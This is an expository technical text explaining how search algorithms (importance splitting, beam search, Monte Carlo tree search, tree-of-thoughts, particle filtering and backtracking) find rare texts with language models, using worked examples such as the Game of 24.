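Physicists used the same principle long before language models existed. In 1951, Kahn and Harris published a method for estimating how often nuclear particles get through a thick shield, and credited the idea to John von Neumann. *Multistability and rare spontaneous transitions in barotropic β-plane turbulence*, a 2020 study of turbulent flow, traces the idea to unpublished work during the Manhattan Project.

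*Unbiased Simulation of Rare Events in Continuous Time* (Hodgson, Johansen and Pollock, 2021) explains why plain simulation fails for such problems. If a particle gets through with probability p, then N simulated particles give an estimate of p whose relative variance is about 1/(Np). Reducing the standard error to 10% of p therefore takes about 100/p simulations, which is about 10¹⁴ when p = 4⁻²⁰.

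Splitting places a series of imaginary surfaces inside the shield, each deeper than the last. The simulation starts many particles and records what fraction of them reach the first surface. It then replaces each survivor with several copies, which move on independently, and records what fraction of the copies reach the second surface, and so on. The product of all these fractions estimates p. If there are 20 surfaces and a particle has a one-in-four chance of getting from each to the next, making four copies of every survivor keeps the number of particles roughly steady. The simulation can then estimate a probability of about one in a trillion with far fewer than a trillion particles.

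Kahn and Mann (1957), in *Monte Carlo*, illustrated the reasoning with someone throwing two dice, one after the other, to find how often they total three. If the first die shows three or more, the total will be too high, so the second throw can be skipped. This saves a third of all throws. For larger problems, they recommended splitting "interesting" samples into several branches and ending some of the "uninteresting" ones by a random draw, a technique von Neumann and Stanisław Ulam had named Russian roulette. To keep the estimate correct, each of n branches carries 1/n of the original weight, and samples that survive the draw are given more weight.

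Kahn and Mann also compared splitting with importance sampling, which has to alter the random process. That can be difficult if the process is complicated and its probabilities are not available in explicit form. Splitting leaves the process unchanged and adjusts the effort spent on each sample according to where it has gone so far. Stepwise search can likewise use a language model as it is and change only which continuations are kept.

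Hodgson and colleagues note that researchers have rediscovered splitting many times, for instance to study lost data packets in telephone networks and the shapes of long polymer molecules. One common variant keeps the number of samples fixed by copying randomly chosen survivors after each stage to replace the samples that were dropped. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) notes that machine learning researchers call this kind of algorithm particle filtering or sequential Monte Carlo. When applied to text, particle filtering keeps several partial texts at once, repeatedly copying the promising ones and dropping the rest, whereas blockwise best-of-k keeps only one.

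The condition on individual steps also applies to importance splitting. *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (2015) warns that splitting can fail if the chance of getting from one level to the next is too low, because no sample may survive. As a remedy, it describes setting the levels during the simulation. The user fixes the share of samples to keep after each round, and the algorithm places the next level at the point that share has reached. This works if progress is gradual, but not if the process has to make one large, improbable jump. Similarly, a search over text cannot divide up a single rare idea that has no recognisable halfway stage.

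Kahn and Harris wanted to estimate the probability of an event, so they had to keep track of weights, while someone searching for a proof needs only one success and can ignore them. Because of the weights, a poor choice of levels makes the physicists' estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. A search for a single text, however, can fail if a poor step score causes it to discard the only promising beginning. Progress is also harder to measure in a proof search. Depth is a natural measure of how far a particle has gone through a shield, but there is no equally obvious measure of how close an unfinished proof is to success.

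## How do beam search, Monte Carlo tree search and tree-of-thoughts choose their steps?

The searches described so far keep one partial text and never reconsider a choice. Most practical algorithms keep several partial texts, or go back to earlier ones when later steps turn out badly. They all search a tree like the one described earlier, in which each branch is a possible next step and each path from the prompt leads to a finished text.

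In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 play the Game of 24, in which a player makes 24 from four numbers by basic arithmetic, using each number once. One of their examples uses 4, 9, 10 and 13. Suppose a base model starts this puzzle in only three ways and then writes the rest of its solution as a second step. The probabilities below are invented.

| First step | Probability | Second step | Probability after that first step | Probability of the whole text |
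|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 4 + 9 = 13 | 0.6 | A1: 13 + 13 − 10 = 16 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| | | A2: 10 + 13 + 13 = 36 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| | | A3: (13 − 10) × 13 = 39 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| B: 10 + 13 = 23 | 0.3 | B1: 23 + 9 − 4 = 28 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| | | B2: 4 × 9 − 23 = 13 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| C: 13 − 9 = 4 | 0.1 | C1: (10 − 4) × 4 = 24 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| | | C2: 4 + 4 + 10 = 18 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

Only C1 reaches 24, so the target set has a probability of 7%. A and B are dead ends because no combination of the numbers they leave makes 24. Best-of-n would solve this easy puzzle with a few dozen samples, but the search algorithms work the same way when the probabilities are tiny.

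### Beam search scored by likelihood

Classical beam search looks for the most probable text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues trace it to work by Lowerre in 1976 (*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, 2026). The search stores a fixed number b of partial texts, called the beam, each with its total log-probability. At each step it extends every stored text by every token in the vocabulary and adds the new token's log-probability to that text's total. It keeps the b extensions with the highest totals and permanently discards the rest. With b = 4 and GPT-2's vocabulary, it compares about 200,000 extensions per step.

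In the puzzle, a beam of two keeps A (0.6) and B (0.3) and discards C. It then compares the five texts that begin with A or B and returns B1, which has probability 0.27 and gives 28. A beam of one, known as greedy decoding, chooses A and then A1. It misses B1 because the most probable first step doesn't lead to the most probable text. A beam of three keeps C for one step, but C1 ranks only fifth of the seven finished texts. Widening the beam doesn't help, because the score measures probability and the correct answer is improbable.

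This kind of search can still find texts that sampling would almost never produce. For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, even a beam of one finds 100 heads in a row. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) gives a more useful example, a model that writes good 100-word stories but misspells each word with probability 1/10. Only about one sample in 38,000 has no errors, yet the most probable story has none, because the correct spelling of each word is always the most likely. Likelihood search can therefore reach a rare target set that contains the most probable texts, but not one made up of improbable texts, such as C1.

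Beam search works well for finding memorised passages because a model gives them unusually high probabilities. Cooper and colleagues ran beam search from the opening of a passage and added up the probabilities of the near-copies it found. The sum is a lower bound on the chance that a sample would reproduce the passage almost word for word. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, where that chance was about 1%, the lower bound was 89% of the estimate from 10,000 samples, and the search used about as much compute as 20 samples.

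Beam search also ranks partial texts only by their probability so far, ignoring how probable their continuations are. *Uncertainty-Guided Optimization on Large Language Model Search Trees* (Grosse, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that instead estimates how probable the best completion of each partial text might be, and extends the partial text with the best prospects. This method still aims for the most probable text, and it found texts at least as probable as those from earlier methods while extending fewer partial texts.

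### Why the most probable text is often empty or repetitive

The most probable text can be worse than a less probable one. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) built an exact search for translation models and discovered the empty translations mentioned earlier. Each added token lowers a text's probability, so their search could safely drop any partial translation that was already less probable than the best finished one. They used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German.

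| Search | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations | BLEU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam of 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was an empty output. Beam search with a width of 100 still missed the most probable output for 53.6% of sentences. Narrow beams gave usable translations largely because they missed the most probable output.

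An empty translation can be more probable than a good one even if the model rarely produces it. Suppose a model ends its output immediately once in 10,000 times. The empty translation then has a surprisal of 9.2 nats. A good 40-token translation with an average surprisal of 0.5 nats per token has a total of 20 nats, so the empty one is about 49,000 times as probable. In the experiment, the most probable translation was empty for nearly all sentences longer than 40 tokens.

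Yoshida and colleagues argue that even a perfectly trained model can have this problem. They imagine a scientific paper with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good possible abstracts, and training data in which a small share of the abstracts has been replaced with one of ten bad texts. Each good abstract has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰. Each bad text is more probable than any good abstract unless the share replaced is below about 8 in 10³⁰. If that share is one in a trillion, sampling would produce a bad text about once in a trillion draws, but an exact search for the most probable text would return one every time.

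They also ran exact search on Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with 1,000 prompts. The most probable output was empty for 70.7% of the prompts, compared with 16% and 7.7% for two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. Where the original model's most probable output was not empty, most of the prompts were factual questions with a single answer. Open-ended prompts have more good answers, so each answer gets a smaller share of the probability.

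Repetition is the other common failure. Once a phrase has appeared several times, the model gives it a high probability of appearing again, and each repeat raises that probability. If every token of a loop has probability 0.99, 100 tokens of it add only about 1 nat of surprisal, while 100 tokens of a story at 1.4 nats per token add 140. A search that maximises probability will therefore choose a loop over the story if it finds one. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of text generation methods, describes a partial remedy called diverse beam search, which divides the beam into groups and rewards differences between them.

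Dividing a text's log-probability by its length removes the advantage of short texts, but repetitive loops still have an advantage. Yoshida and colleagues instead searched for the most probable text of a given length. With a translation model and a story model, these texts were almost always fluent when they were long enough to hold a complete sentence. However, exact search takes so much computation that the test only covered texts of up to 12 tokens.

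In 2026, classical beam search is a specialist tool. Aboulalaâ writes that it has disappeared from conversational systems, which sample instead, but is still excellent for translation, speech recognition and summarisation, where the input largely determines the output. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) lists it among the most widely used text generation methods. Beam widths are usually about 3 to 5, because quality falls when the beam is too wide.

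### Beam search scored by a judge

Researchers in mathematical reasoning often use "beam search" for an algorithm with a different score. In the version that *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) describes, the base model samples several candidate next steps for each partial solution in the beam. Each step is usually a line or paragraph of reasoning. A process reward model, which is trained to score intermediate steps, rates every candidate. The search keeps only the partial solutions with the highest ratings and repeats. If the beam holds only one partial solution, this is the blockwise best-of-K method described earlier.

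The base model's probabilities now affect only which candidates appear. The search then keeps candidates based on their ratings alone, so an improbable step can beat a probable one. The claim about rare target sets is about this form of beam search.

Suppose the judge scores A, B and C at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The value function would give 0, 0 and 0.7, so the scores are imperfect, but they still rank C first. If the search draws 16 candidates for the first step, C is among them with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%, compared with 34% for four candidates. If C is drawn, a beam of two keeps it and probably A. The model then samples continuations of both, and if C1 appears, the judge only has to check that it equals 24.

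A wider beam protects against small scoring errors. If the judge had given C only 0.25, C would have come second and a beam of two would have kept it. At 0.1, C would have come third and the search would have discarded it. Beam search never returns to a discarded text, even if everything in the beam later turns out to be worthless.

Several variants change what happens between sampling and selection. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) describes lookahead search, in which the model writes up to k more steps from each candidate before the judge rates it. The extra steps can expose a dead end that the candidate alone doesn't show, but they take more computation. Ordinary judged beam search is the case k = 0. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyses a version that also filters candidates by a confidence threshold, so the beam can shrink when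 few candidates look good.

Steps of unequal length can slow the search. In the version that *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) describes, the judge rates the candidates only after all of them are complete, so one long step can delay every other partial solution.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search keeps the whole tree it has explored instead of a fixed number of partial texts, so it can leave a branch and return to it later. Rémi Coulom published an early version for game-playing programs in 2006, and DeepMind later combined the method with neural networks.

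The search runs many rounds, called simulations. For each branch it stores the number of visits n, the average score Q of those visits, and the prior P, which is the probability the model gives to that step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a simulation into four phases:

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the search follows the branch with the highest selection score, and repeats this until it reaches a point it has not explored.
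2. **Expansion.** It adds that point to the tree, together with the possible next steps and their priors.
3. **Evaluation.** It estimates the value of the new point. For text, this can be a step score, or an outcome score if the text is finished.
4. **Backup.** It adds that value to the averages of all the branches on the route and increases their visit counts by one.

The usual selection score is the PUCT rule, short for "predictor upper confidence bounds for trees":

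Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

N is the total number of visits to all branches that start from the same point, and c is a constant. Q favours steps that have gone well. The other term is an exploration bonus proportional to the prior. It shrinks as the search visits a branch and slowly grows while the search visits the alternatives. Q has to be on a fixed scale for this balance to work. DeepMind's MuZero, which learned several board games and Atari games, rescales values to between 0 and 1 using the lowest and highest values found in the tree so far, according to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019).

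The next table shows the rule applied to the puzzle, with c = 1.5 and the same judge's scores for A, B and C. A finished text scores 1 if it equals 24 and 0 otherwise. New branches start with Q = 0, and ties go to the branch with the higher prior.

| Simulation | Selection score of A | Selection score of B | Selection score of C | Route | Value backed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | 0.3 |
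| 2 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.15 | A, A1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.21 | B | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.26 | A, A2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.30 | B, B1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.34 | A, A3 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.37 | A, A1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.40 | B, B1 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.42 | A, A2 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.45 | C | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.74 | C, C1 | 1 |

In simulation 3, for example, the search has visited A twice, with scores of 0.3 and 0, so Q is 0.15. The bonus for A is 1.5 × 0.6 × √2 / 3 = 0.42, for a total of 0.57. B has no visits yet, and its bonus of 1.5 × 0.3 × √2 = 0.64 is higher than A's total. As A and B keep failing, their averages fall, and C's bonus exceeds their totals in simulation 10.

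The tree search can also recover from a bad judgement. If the judge had given C only 0.1, a beam of two would have kept A and B and lost the solution. The tree search would still have tried C in simulation 10, gone back to A and B, then returned to C in simulation 16 and found C1.

Game-playing programs often choose their move by visit count. After 11 simulations, A has six visits, B three and C two, so this method would still favour A. Someone looking for a solution can ignore the counts and take C1, since the outcome score has already confirmed it.

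### The cost of a low prior

The bonus for an untried branch is c × P × √N, so a low prior can delay its first visit for a very long time. Suppose the prior is 1/10,000, c is 1.5, and the best branch has an average score 0.1 above the starting value of the untried one. If we ignore the best branch's own small bonus, the search tries the new branch when

1.5 × (1/10,000) × √N > 0.1,

which requires about 440,000 visits. The number of visits grows with the square of 1/P, so a prior ten times lower takes a hundred times as many.

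MuZero uses a constant that starts at 1.25 and grows with the logarithm of the number of visits. This growth makes little difference at first but helps a great deal when the prior is tiny. The table shows both rules, again with a gap of 0.1, and the average number of independent draws the base model would need to write the step.

| Prior of the step | Visits before the first try, c = 1.5 | Visits with MuZero's growing constant | Draws from the base model |
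|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 44 | 64 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,400 | 4,700 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 440,000 | 105,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 4.4 billion | 104 million | 1 million |

With c = 1.5, the PUCT rule takes longer than plain sampling to try any step whose prior probability is below about 1 in 225. It concentrates the search on steps the model already favours, which saves work when those steps are right but wastes it when the solution needs an unusual step.

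MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games. With that many simulations and the same gap, it would never try a move with a prior below about 1 in 365. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) confirms that MuZero visits only high-prior moves when simulations are limited. MuZero adds random noise to the priors at the root so that it can try other moves.

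The form of the bonus also affects whether the search tries an unlikely step. *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) explains that in an older rule, UCB1, the bonus grows only with the square root of the logarithm of N. *Scattered Forest Search* (2024), which searches for computer programs, tested a rule that combines this slower growth with priors taken from a language model's token probabilities. Under such a rule, no feasible number of visits would let a step with a prior of 1/10,000 overcome a gap of 0.1.

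### Tree-of-thoughts

Tree-of-thoughts uses a language model both to propose steps and to judge them. Yao and colleagues call each step a thought, which is an equation in the Game of 24, a word or two in a crossword, and a whole plan in a writing task. Someone has to choose how large a thought should be for each kind of problem.

In tree-of-thoughts, the model can propose thoughts in two ways. It can sample them independently, which works well for long thoughts such as paragraphs, because separate samples usually differ. For short thoughts, independent samples are often identical, so the model instead lists several possible next steps in a single reply.

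It can also judge in two ways. In the Game of 24, the model labelled the numbers left after each equation "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and the program turned these labels into scores. The prompt encouraged quick trials and common sense. C, for example, leaves 4, 4 and 10, and a quick trial shows that 4 × (10 − 4) = 24. The researchers sampled each judgement three times to make it more reliable. For writing, where a single plan is hard to score, the model compared several plans and voted for the best.

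An ordinary search algorithm then uses these scores. Breadth-first search keeps the b best partial solutions at each level, with b = 5 for the Game of 24. This is judged beam search with the language model as its own judge, and it cannot return to discarded solutions. Depth-first search follows the most promising thought until it finishes or the score drops below a threshold, then goes back to the previous branching point. If the model wrongly rated A highest in the puzzle, breadth-first search with b = 1 would keep only A, while depth-first search could try A's continuations, reject them and go back to C.

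Yao and colleagues found that about 60% of GPT-4's ordinary step-by-step attempts had already failed after the first equation. They give the example of starting with "4 + 9", which is step A.

Each judgement takes additional calls to the model. Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, avoid this cost by using the model's own probabilities to guide the search. Their method, Levin tree search, always extends the partial text with the lowest ratio of

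number of steps / probability.

In the puzzle, A has a ratio of 1/0.6 = 1.7, B has 3.3 and C has 10. The search extends A, then B. B1 now has the lowest ratio, 2/0.27 = 7.4, so the search returns it as the answer. If the search continued past wrong answers, it would eventually reach C1, which has a ratio of 28.6.

The ratio is also an upper limit on the number of texts the search extends before it reaches a given solution, provided the solution is in the tree. For the earlier 20-step problem, in which a solution has probability 4⁻²⁰, the limit is 20 × 4²⁰, or about 22 trillion. This guarantee is no better than best-of-n's. Levin tree search can return to any branch and makes no calls to a judge, but without a judge it cannot distinguish a good improbable text from the many bad ones.

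### Particle filtering

Particle filtering randomly chooses which of its partial texts, called particles, to copy and which to drop. In the puzzle, ten particles would on average start as six copies of A, three of B and one of C. The search then draws ten new particles from these with replacement, weighting each by the judge's score, which is 0.3 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.5 for C. On average this leaves 6.2 copies of A, 2.1 of B and 1.7 of C. Each copy then continues independently.

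Unlike beam search, this selection gives low-scoring texts a chance of surviving. Several copies of a promising text can also develop in different directions. The judge's effect is gradual, since these scores raise C's share only from 10% to 17%. With the exact value function, A and B would score 0, and all ten new particles would be copies of C. But if none of the ten had started with C, which happens 35% of the time, there would be no C to copy. Like beam search, particle filtering can't recover a text once all its copies are gone.

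### The proposal limit

A judge can choose only among the candidates that the search proposes. A program that plays Go can list all 362 possible moves, including a pass. Language models have larger vocabularies, which Grosse and colleagues put at 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, and their search considers only the most probable tokens at each point. If a step is a sentence or a thought, no program can list all the possibilities, so the search samples some number k of them.

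When a search samples k candidates for each step, it will seldom include a step with a probability far below 1/k, just as best-of-n seldom includes a rare whole text. A step with probability 1/1,000 appears among 16 candidates about 1.6% of the time. Pendurkar and Sharon point out that sampling can remove the best branch before the search compares it with any other. Their limit on the number of extensions therefore applies only to solutions inside the sampled tree.

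Sampling loses little if good steps are reasonably likely. Hubert and colleagues trained versions of MuZero that searched only a sample of the possible moves at each step. In Go, a version that sampled 50 moves performed almost as well as the one that searched all 362. In Ms. Pac-Man, an Atari game with 18 actions, two samples were too few, but three performed almost as well as the full version.

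Search may work less well for text than this result suggests. MuZero trains its network to imitate the outcome of its own searches, which makes good moves found in one search more likely to be proposed in later ones. Searching with a fixed base model doesn't change the model's probabilities, so a step that was rare at the start stays rare.

Hubert and colleagues' method avoids penalising a rare step twice. Under the PUCT rule with the original priors, a step of probability 1/10,000 would first have to appear among the samples, and the search would then try it only after hundreds of thousands of visits. Their method corrects the prior for how the steps were sampled. If the samples come directly from the model's distribution, 50 different sampled steps each get a prior of 1/50, whatever their original probabilities. With c = 1.5 and a gap of 0.1, the search then tries the rare step after about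 11 visits, but getting it into the sample still takes about 10,000 draws.

A tree search need not fix the number of candidates in advance. Standard tree searches for language models give each point a set number of branches and never add more, according to *Wider or Deeper?* (Inoue, Misaki and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's alternative, the search can also ask the model for another candidate at any point in the tree. It estimates a range of likely scores for this option and for each existing branch, draws one score at random from each range and follows the option with the highest score. If the existing branches do badly, the search is more likely to add a new one. Each point in this tree is a complete answer, and going deeper means revising it using feedback such as failed tests, but the same idea would work for partial texts. Progressive widening, an older technique for games, also adds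 branches to a point as the search visits it more often.

Another approach is to raise the probability of the rare step. Hubert and colleagues let the search sample at a higher temperature, which makes improbable moves more common, and correct the priors accordingly. Asking for a list, as in tree-of-thoughts, has a similar effect. A model that has already listed the obvious steps has to produce something else for the next item, so a step that almost never appears in independent samples may well appear fifth on a list. Each item depends on the ones before it, so its probability differs from the one the base model would give it in an independent sample. If a different prompt or temperature raises a step's probability from 1/10,000 to 1/100, the search needs only about 100 candidates to find it, but the judge then has to reject many more bad ones.

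## How good must the judgement of unfinished text be?

Stepwise search solves the 20-step problem easily with a perfect step score, but real scores are sometimes wrong. Suppose the score passes every correct step and 1% of wrong ones, and the search redraws each step until a candidate passes. Of 400 candidates, about 100 are correct and pass, as do about 3 of the 300 wrong ones. The probability that an accepted step is correct is therefore 100/103, and the probability that all 20 are correct is (100/103)²⁰, or 55%. If the search can draw at most 16 candidates per step, the probability of completing all 20 steps correctly is 47%, compared with 82% for a perfect score with the same limit.

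If the score passes a fraction f of the wrong steps, the chance of success is 1/(1 + 3f)²⁰.

| Wrong steps that pass | Accepted steps that are correct | Chance of a correct solution | Average cost with restarts, in complete samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 94% | 4.2 |
| 1% | 97% | 55% | 7 |
| 10% | 77% | 0.5% | 585 |
| 30% | 53% | 1 in 376,000 | 790,000 |
| All | 25% | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 1.1 trillion |

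In the last row the score gives no guidance, and the search does no better than the base model at 4⁻²⁰.

The last column shows how much an outcome score can recover. Its figures assume that the step score checks only whether each new step follows from the ones before, so a run with an undetected error continues to the end. A reliable outcome score then rejects the finished text, and the search starts again. At a 10% error rate, one run in 190 succeeds. Running the search 190 times is feasible, whereas best-of-n would need about a trillion samples.

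The outcome score can also be much less strict than in best-of-n. At the 10% error rate, stepwise search produces 189 wrong solutions for every correct one. If an outcome test passes 1% of wrong solutions, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the step score, it would pass about two wrong solutions for every correct one. With best-of-n, the same test would pass billions.

Restarts help less as solutions get longer. With 100 steps, a 1% error rate gives a 5% chance of success per run, and a 10% error rate gives one success in 250 billion runs. Keeping the chance at 55% requires an error rate of 0.2%, compared with 1% for 20 steps. The tolerable error rate per step is roughly inversely proportional to the number of steps.

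A score can also reject correct steps. If it rejects half of them at random, the search has to draw more candidates, and a 1% rate of wrong passes does as much damage as a 2% rate would if no correct steps were rejected. Consistently rejecting one necessary step is much worse, because the search then can't solve the problem however many candidates it draws.

### Why trial completions are not enough

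An obvious way to estimate the value function at any point is to have the base model complete the text many times from there and count the successes. This works near the end of a solution but fails at the beginning, where accurate estimates matter just as much to the search.

In the 20-step problem, a correct partial solution with five steps left has a value of 4⁻⁵, or 1 in 1,024. A thousand completions produce about one success on average, and none 38% of the time. With ten steps left, a thousand completions have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a success. After a correct first step, the value is 1 in 275 billion. If we sampled a thousand completions from a correct first step and a thousand from a wrong one, all of them would almost certainly fail, and we could not tell which step was correct. Telling them apart would take hundreds of billions of completions, which is about as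 much work as solving the problem by best-of-n.

Training a network to predict the value does not remove this difficulty. In the common method, as Rohatgi and colleagues describe it, researchers sample complete texts from the base model, score them, and train the network to predict each score from the beginning of its text. For the 20-step problem, 50,000 such texts would almost certainly all be failures, so the network would learn to predict zero everywhere, and its measured error would be almost zero.

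One of their examples shows how misleading a small error can be. A model writes 40 random binary digits, and only one particular string is correct. A score gives zero to every text of up to 20 digits and the exact value to every longer one. The score is never off by more than one in a million, because the true value of a correct 20-digit beginning is only 2⁻²⁰. But the search gets no guidance until it has guessed the first 21 digits, which happens about once in two million tries. The error must therefore be small relative to the true value, which is tiny for any target set that needs stepwise search.

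The search therefore needs a way to judge early steps that doesn't rely on the outcomes of ordinary samples. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026), a paper on generating sentences that contain a chosen grammatical construction, notes that the ideal step score is generally intractable, and that people either design a substitute by hand or learn one. It gives the example of rewarding partial sentences that already contain words typical of the construction. Such sub-goals are useful when a program can check them directly. If a program could check the result of every fifth step in the 20-step problem, the search would need about 1,024 draws for each block of five steps, without any estimate of the final outcome.

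A score for unfinished text can also be trained on easier problems. Ordinary sampling solves five-step problems often enough to train a score, which may then help with 20-step problems if they use the same kinds of steps. Known solutions can extend this training. The model can start from the tenth step of a known 20-step solution and write five more steps, and a score that is already reliable five steps from the end can judge the result. That judgement can be used to train the score on the tenth step, and repeating the process trains it on earlier steps. In both cases, the score must also work on problems that nobody has solved yet, and success on the training problems doesn't guarantee that.

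### A score that sees only the present

Some rules are easy to check on unfinished text, such as whether a sentence so far contains the letter "e". Rohatgi and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, for a one-sentence story of 32 tokens without that letter. It obeyed in only 6 of 10,000 samples. Best-of-n could still find such a sentence, but it couldn't find a whole page that follows the same rule. A success rate of 6 in 10,000 over 32 tokens corresponds to a 79% chance of avoiding the letter at each token. At that rate, a 500-token text would avoid it with probability about 10⁻⁵⁰.

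The standard solution is to mask the forbidden tokens. At each step, the program removes every token that contains an "e" and draws from the rest in proportion to their probabilities. The output always obeys the rule, but it can be awkward. In one sample, the model wrote that someone wanted to buy two "hamburgars". After "hamburg", the model presumably put nearly all of its probability on endings with an "e". The mask removed those, so the program had to draw from endings that the model would almost never write.

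The mistake was to write "hamburg" in the first place. In an example with invented numbers, the model gives "hamburg" a probability of 10% and "tacos" 5%. It can continue without an "e" 0.1% of the time after "hamburg" and 80% of the time after "tacos". A value function would weight each word by that chance, making "tacos" 400 times as likely as "hamburg". The mask gives both words the same score because neither contains an "e", so "hamburg" stays twice as likely.

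Masking can also get stuck. In these experiments, the program sampled 32 candidate tokens at a time and sampled again if all of them contained an "e". One 16-token text took 148,251 rounds of sampling. The program checked the rule perfectly at every step, but the check covered only the text so far, not how it could continue.

### How small errors build up

An exact value function gives exact sampling because the intermediate values cancel. They cancel because the value of an unfinished text equals its average value after the base model adds one more step.

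An approximate score need not equal its own average one step later. Each unfinished text along the way then multiplies the probability of the finished text by an extra factor,

(score of the text) / (average score after one more step).

These factors can build up even if every score is nearly right. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with their three-letter example, in which the target set contains every string without a c. Suppose the score is exact, except that it overrates every text ending in a by 10%. The search then writes a with probability 52.4% instead of 50%. It repeats this error at every letter, so over 100 letters the string of all a's becomes about 105 times as likely as it should be, and the string of all b's about 130 times less likely.

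Every string still avoids c, so the error doesn't matter to someone who will accept any such string, but someone who needs one with an unusually large number of b's might never see it. The researchers measure the overall distortion with total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs. In this example, it grows with the error times the square root of the length, until the two distributions barely overlap.

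A score can also fail to guide the search because it is delayed. In another of their examples, a model writes random binary digits, and in the desired distribution each digit is a one 73% of the time. The score is the exact value function delayed by one digit, so all candidates for the next digit get the same score. The search therefore writes ones only half the time, like the base model, even though the score is always within a factor of 2 of the true value.

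If a wrong step in the 20-step example showed up in the score only after the next step was written, a search that can't go back would have to start over after every mistake and would need about a trillion attempts. A search that could undo one step would need to write only about 160 steps in total, since it would try four candidates on average for each step and write one more step to test each candidate.

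Scores trained on outcomes can have this problem when some points in a text are much harder to judge than others. Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small model to write strings of balanced brackets and gave it unusual beginnings to complete. For one beginning, a forward-only search (one that never removes a step) succeeded about half the time. When it failed, its first mistake was most often at the fourth, fifth, sixth or eighth of 17 positions. The average score fell soon afterwards, but by then the search couldn't correct the mistake.

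### Beam search with an exact value function

The value function is an average over completions, so the steps with the highest value do not always lead to the best text. This is not a problem for a pass/fail outcome if the search can compare every possible next token. The current value is the average of the values after each possible next token, weighted by the token's probability, so at least one token has a value at least as high. Always choosing the token with the highest value therefore keeps the value above zero, and the finished text passes.

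Graded outcomes are different. Rohatgi and colleagues consider strings of binary digits in which the first digit decides between a safe option and a gamble. For 40 digits, their example works as follows:

| First digit | Final score | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always about 2 in a million | 2 in a million |
| 0 | 1 if the last 20 digits are all zeros, otherwise 0 | 1 in a million |

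Only the first digit and the last 20 affect a text's value, so the value stays the same from the first digit to the 20th. Beam search therefore ranks every text that starts with 1 above those that start with 0. By the 20th digit there are more than half a million texts that start with 1, so even a beam of half a million discards every text that starts with 0, and its final score is 2 in a million. Sampling in proportion to value can keep texts that start with 0, and it reaches the top score a third of the time.

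A score that measured the best possible outcome instead of the average would let beam search succeed with a beam of one. But such a score is harder to learn, because ordinary completions can be used to estimate the average and rarely include the best outcome.

### Backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy for accumulated errors is a method called VGB, short for value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking. It treats generation as a random walk on the tree of unfinished texts. At each move, the walk can add a step or remove the latest one, with these relative weights:

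- Each possible next step has a weight equal to its base probability times the score of the text with that step added.
- Removing the latest step has a weight equal to the score of the current text.

The walk also stays where it is half the time, which the proof needs for technical reasons. Apart from the option to go back, the method is the same as the forward-only search.

If the scores are exact, the forward weights add up to the score of the current text, so the walk is equally likely to go forward or back. If the continuations are worse than the text's score suggested, the forward weights are smaller and the walk will probably go back, so low scores that appear only after a bad step are still useful.

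In the letter example, Rohatgi and colleagues gave every text without an "e" a score that assumes a fixed chance α of avoiding the letter at each remaining token. The walk goes forward or back in the ratio of p to α, where p is the model's probability of writing a next token without an "e". With α = 0.3 and a typical p of 0.79, it goes forward on 72% of its moves. After "hamburg", with the invented p of 0.001, it goes forward on 0.3% of its moves and otherwise removes the word's latest token. For a wide range of α, another language model rated VGB's sentences more coherent than those from masking. A rough guess at how hard the rule is to obey was therefore enough, and the score required no training.

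VGB can sample correctly even when its intermediate scores are wrong. If each of the walk's weights is multiplied by the base probability of the text it is leaving, the weight for adding a step equals the weight for removing it. Both are the base probability of the longer text times its score. In such a walk, the long-run share of time spent at each text is proportional to the total weight of its connections. A finished text connects only to the text one step shorter, so its share is proportional to its base probability times its outcome score. The scores of unfinished texts affect how quickly the walk approaches its long-run behavior, but not the final proportions among finished texts.

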